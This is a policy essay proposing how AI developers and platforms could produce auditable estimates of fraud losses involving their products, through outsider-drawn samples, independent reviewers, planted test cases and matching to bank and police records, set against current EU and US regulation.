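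In preliminary findings in December 2026, the European Commission faulted Meta's assessment of the risk from scam ads. It also noted that this risk had stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and pointed to the 159 million ads and 16 million accounts it had removed. Those counts don't answer the criticism, because they don't measure the probability or size of a loss.

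Researchers could test the numbers more directly. Under rules in force since October 29, 2025, approved researchers can request platform data to study systemic risks and can work on it in a secure environment. But KPMG found that platforms had received no requests during the period its review covers, so auditors could check only the procedures for handling them. In October 2025 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access to data. Even with full access, researchers could measure only the prevalence of scams, not the losses.

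Outside groups' reports provide another partial check. Debunk.org is a "trusted flagger", an organisation whose reports platforms must handle first. According to its *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work* (2026), 1,468 of its reports between April and December 2025 led Meta to remove about 5.9 million ads. Meta's own figures imply that 8% of the 159 million scam ads it removed that year, or about 12.7 million, were removed after someone had reported them. If both counted ads in the same way, one small group would account for almost half of those 12.7 million. The definitions probably differ, but outsiders would need the list of ads behind each figure to find out.

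| Check | Did it test the number? | Did it test the process? |
|---|---|---|
| EY's audit of Meta | The calculation, but not reviewers' judgments; no scam figure | Yes |
| Digital Services Act audits | Some moderation counts; no scam prevalence or losses | Yes |
| Researcher access under the same law | It could test prevalence, but not losses alone | Not its purpose |
| Regulators' Ad Library searches | No, because they weren't a random sample | No |
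| Trusted flaggers' reports | No, but they reveal ads the platform missed | Only how it responds to reports |

### What AI laws and proposals ask for

Laws for AI developers focus on rare, severe events. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act lists four risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation could include some large campaigns of deception, but neither the law nor the code calls for developers to estimate how much money fraud victims lost.

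California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers theft by deception only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident causes more than $1 billion in damage or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. If fraudsters used a model in 200,000 separate scams that cost $10,000 each, victims would lose $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but neither law requires them to estimate fraud losses.

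The Digital Services Act may soon come closer to requiring such an estimate. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, as Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to meet the additional duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. If the Commission expects the same of ChatGPT as of Facebook, OpenAI will have to assess how probable and how severe ChatGPT's risks are. Probability multiplied by severity is close to an expected loss, although the law doesn't require OpenAI to express it in money. It is also unclear how far duties designed for a search engine cover a fraudster's use of ChatGPT to draft messages.

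Rules on fraud itself are rarer. The long list in Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* includes only one report devoted to fraud, which Taiwanese law requires.

In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit, proposed giving auditors secure access to non-public information so they can check AI developers' safety and security claims. These auditors could test a developer's estimate of fraud losses if the developer made one. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that developers share what they find in their logs only when it suits them. It proposes that governments set up an exchange to combine warning signs from AI developers, cloud companies and others. The exchange would help investigators connect cases, but it wouldn't verify anyone's estimate of total fraud losses.

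The Paris Peace Forum argued in its July 2026 white paper that the main gap in governing AI and cyberattacks is evidence about actual misuse. In its view, policymakers can usually assume that attackers use AI, and should ask how much capability it adds and what harm results. No agreed standard exists for recording an incident as AI-related, so pooling everyone's data might still not answer those questions. The Forum planned a yearly index, starting in November 2026, to combine what its partners publish or choose to contribute. Each partner would keep control of its own data, so the index would not check the partners' numbers or the processes behind them. The index would also cover cyberattacks in general rather than losses from fraud.

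### Fixing the definitions and drawing the sample

A developer could let outsiders check its estimate without publishing its users' conversations. Suppose a developer with 100 million accounts worldwide wants to estimate how much US residents lost in 2026 to frauds involving its model.

**1. The developer publishes its definitions first.** Before anyone looks at the data, it states that it will count money that US residents paid in 2026, before refunds, in completed frauds in which the fraudster used the model at any point. It also defines fraud, explains how it will group linked accounts into one operator, and names the analysis it will run. It deposits a dated copy with a regulator or a public archive. If a definition works badly, the developer can change it but must publish the results under both versions.

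The developer can publish its definition of fraud without showing fraudsters how to avoid being counted, because the definition doesn't have to reveal how the developer detects them. For example, knowing that deceiving people into paying counts as fraud doesn't help a fraudster evade detection.

**2. An outsider draws the sample.** The developer gives every account a random code and publishes a digital fingerprint of the full list, a short string that would change if anyone altered the list. After the fingerprint is published, the outsider chooses a random number, which a public program uses to select the accounts. This prevents the developer from dropping an awkward account after the draw and the outsider from picking accounts that would make a good story.

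The developer could still leave accounts off the list. To test for this, the outsider can secretly open accounts beforehand and check that they appear. If the outsider opened 50 accounts and the developer left out 10% of all accounts at random, the chance that all 50 would appear is only 0.5%. Some of the secret accounts should behave suspiciously, since a developer would most want to leave out accounts like those.

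The sample should cover days that nobody at the company knows in advance and include extra accounts with high risk scores. An operator with 100 accounts is about 100 times as likely to enter the sample as an operator with one, so the analysis has to give each of that operator's accounts a hundredth of the weight. Otherwise, resellers and large gangs would inflate the count of operators.

Drawing the sample reveals little about users, because the outsider sees only codes. A harder problem is that business customers with no-retention contracts leave few conversations to sample. The developer should state what share of use these contracts cover and widen the range of its estimate to allow for fraud in that use.

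### Judging the accounts

**3. Independent reviewers should judge the sample in a secure setting.** The reviewers work on the developer's premises or on locked-down computers, see conversations with names and contact details removed, and take away only totals. Two of them judge each account, and a third settles disagreements. Meta describes the same arrangement for its own prevalence samples, but those reviewers follow Meta's instructions. Here, a regulator or an independent fund should choose and pay the reviewers.

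Privacy is the most serious objection to the procedure. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and almost everyone in a random sample will have done nothing wrong. Removing names helps, but a detailed conversation can still identify someone. An AI model can reduce the intrusion by reading the sample first, inside the developer's systems, so that human reviewers see only the suspicious accounts and a small random share of the rest. The best justification for the remaining intrusion is that companies already examine conversations to ban people, while these reviewers would read a few thousand accounts once a year, under rules that users can read.

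A developer with 100 million accounts could afford to have two reviewers check 20,000 accounts. If each reviewer spends ten minutes per account, at an assumed $50 an hour, the review would cost about $333,000.

**4. Planting known test cases.** The outsider's team opens accounts and uses methods from closed police cases to run imitation scams on colleagues who have agreed to play the targets. It mixes these accounts into the sample without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers recognise 70 of 100, their sensitivity is about 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 78%. The analyst then removes the planted accounts from the count and divides the number of real cases found by 0.7. The team should also plant harmless look-alikes, such as a novelist writing a con artist's dialogue or a couple who need a translator, to find out how often the reviewers flag innocent people.

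Imitation scams break the developer's rules and could expose the testers to legal trouble. A senior official at the company can give written permission in advance without knowing which accounts the testers will use. The team should keep its scripts secret so that those being tested can't prepare for them, but methods from closed cases would teach criminals little. The larger weakness is that planted cases resemble scams that police already understand. Reviewers will probably miss more scams of new kinds, so the measured sensitivity is likely to be too high.

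### Connecting accounts to money

**5. Matching a sample of banned accounts to bank or police cases.** The developer draws 300 operators at random from those it banned for fraud during the year and extracts the wallet addresses, phone numbers, bank accounts and websites from their conversations. Banks and police look for the same details in their case files. Private set intersection lets them add up the losses in matching cases without exchanging full lists. If those losses total $9 million, the recorded loss averages $30,000 per sampled operator.

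Banned operators may differ from those the developer didn't catch, so the developer should also match the fraudsters whom reviewers found in the random sample. That group will be smaller, but a large difference in average loss between the two would suggest that banned operators aren't typical. Matching will miss victims who told nobody and frauds in which the payment details never appeared in the conversation, so the estimate needs a separate factor for the share of the money that matching can find.

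Legal exposure is the main obstacle. Once a developer knows that its users took $9 million from identifiable people, those people may sue. Banks and developers also face limits on what customer data they can share. A regulator could act as the intermediary and return only totals. Legislators could prevent plaintiffs from using the estimate as evidence while still letting them sue over the company's conduct. US law similarly bars the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on air accidents from civil suits for damages.

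A platform that doesn't measure the fraud it enables also takes a legal risk. The Commission's preliminary case against Meta is based partly on the allegation that Meta assessed its risks inadequately, and the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue. The Commission also suggests that Meta exchange signals about suspicious content with banks, which would make some of this matching easier.

### Publishing, comparing and repeating

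**6. Publish a range, each factor and the code.** For the invented developer, the published table might look like this:

| Factor | Central value | 90% range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud operators with US victims | 6,000 | 3,000 to 12,000 | Random sample, corrected with planted cases |
| Recorded loss per operator | $30,000 | $18,000 to $50,000 | Matching with banks and police |
| Share of losses that matching finds | 30% | 15% to 60% | Victim surveys and tests of the matching |

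The central estimate of involved loss (not added loss) is 6,000 × $30,000 / 0.3 = $600 million. If the errors are independent and lognormal, the 90% range is about $200 million to $1.8 billion.

Outsiders could rerun the code with different assumptions. If someone with good evidence that matching finds only 15% of losses entered that figure, the central estimate would double to $1.2 billion. Publishing the code needn't help fraudsters, because the code combines totals and contains no detection rules.

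A company has good reason to fear publishing its estimate, because newspapers would probably quote the $1.8 billion and a competitor that had measured nothing would look cleaner. Meta's internal estimates became a liability once they leaked, and other companies may have learned from this to avoid making any. One argument for publishing is that critics will produce a number anyway, perhaps by multiplying an unexplained share by a national total. A better remedy is a law requiring all large developers to publish on the same day, so that no company gains by not measuring.

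**7. Compare the result with national totals.** The central estimate of $600 million is about 0.9% of the $68 billion in Gallup's survey and about 7% of the $8.2 billion that the survey's answers about AI would imply. If the developer had estimated $20 billion, either its figure or the survey would have to be badly wrong. If the developer supplied most of the AI that people use, 7% would look suspiciously low, and the analyst should check whether reviewers had missed many fraudsters or whether fraudsters preferred other models.

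Comparing an estimate with national totals is worthwhile because it takes almost no work and can expose a tenfold error, even though the totals are too uncertain to confirm the estimate. A developer could cite that uncertainty to dismiss an unwelcome comparison.

**8. The developer commits to publishing a new estimate on the same day every year, whatever the result.** The publication date is public, but the developer keeps the sampling days secret, so a brief clean-up before the deadline achieves little. Staff who want a lower figure have to reduce fraud throughout the year, or hide it well enough that neither the reviewers nor the planted cases reveal it.

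Methods will change, and a new method can change the estimate even when the amount of fraud stays the same. Meta said in March 2026 that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence and would show the results in its next reports. In the year it changes methods, a developer should apply both the old and new methods to the same sample and publish both results. This adds to the cost, but without it nobody can compare estimates from before and after the change.

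### Small developers and open-weight models

A developer with 500,000 accounts can't afford all of this, but it can do more than publish a count of bans. Reviewing 3,000 accounts in the same way would cost about $50,000. If the reviewers found no fraud, the upper limit on the fraud rate would be 0.1%, or 500 accounts, before any correction for cases they failed to recognise. Several small developers could share reviewers and planted cases, and pool their banned accounts for matching. The resulting average loss would be for the whole group, so each company using the figure would have to say so.

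Open-weight developers have no list of users to sample and no conversations to review, except on services that host the model and keep logs.

| Step | Small developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish definitions | Yes | Yes |
| Outsider draws the sample | Yes, with fewer accounts | Only on hosted services |
| Independent review | Yes, with shared reviewers | Only on hosted services |
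| Planted cases | Yes, from a shared set | Only on hosted services |
| Match to bank or police cases | Yes, pooled with others | In reverse, starting from police evidence |
| Publish range, factors and code | Yes | Yes, with a much wider range |
| Compare with national totals | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat on a fixed date | Yes, perhaps every two years | Yes |

For copies that people run themselves, the evidence has to come from the fraudsters' side. Police who raid scam centres could draw a random sample of the computers they seize and record which model files each one contains. If 40 of 200 had a given model, the share would be 20%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 26%. A file on a laptop doesn't prove that anyone used it for fraud, so investigators would also need saved prompts or logs. The sample would also represent only the gangs that police had raided, which may be less careful than the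 rest.
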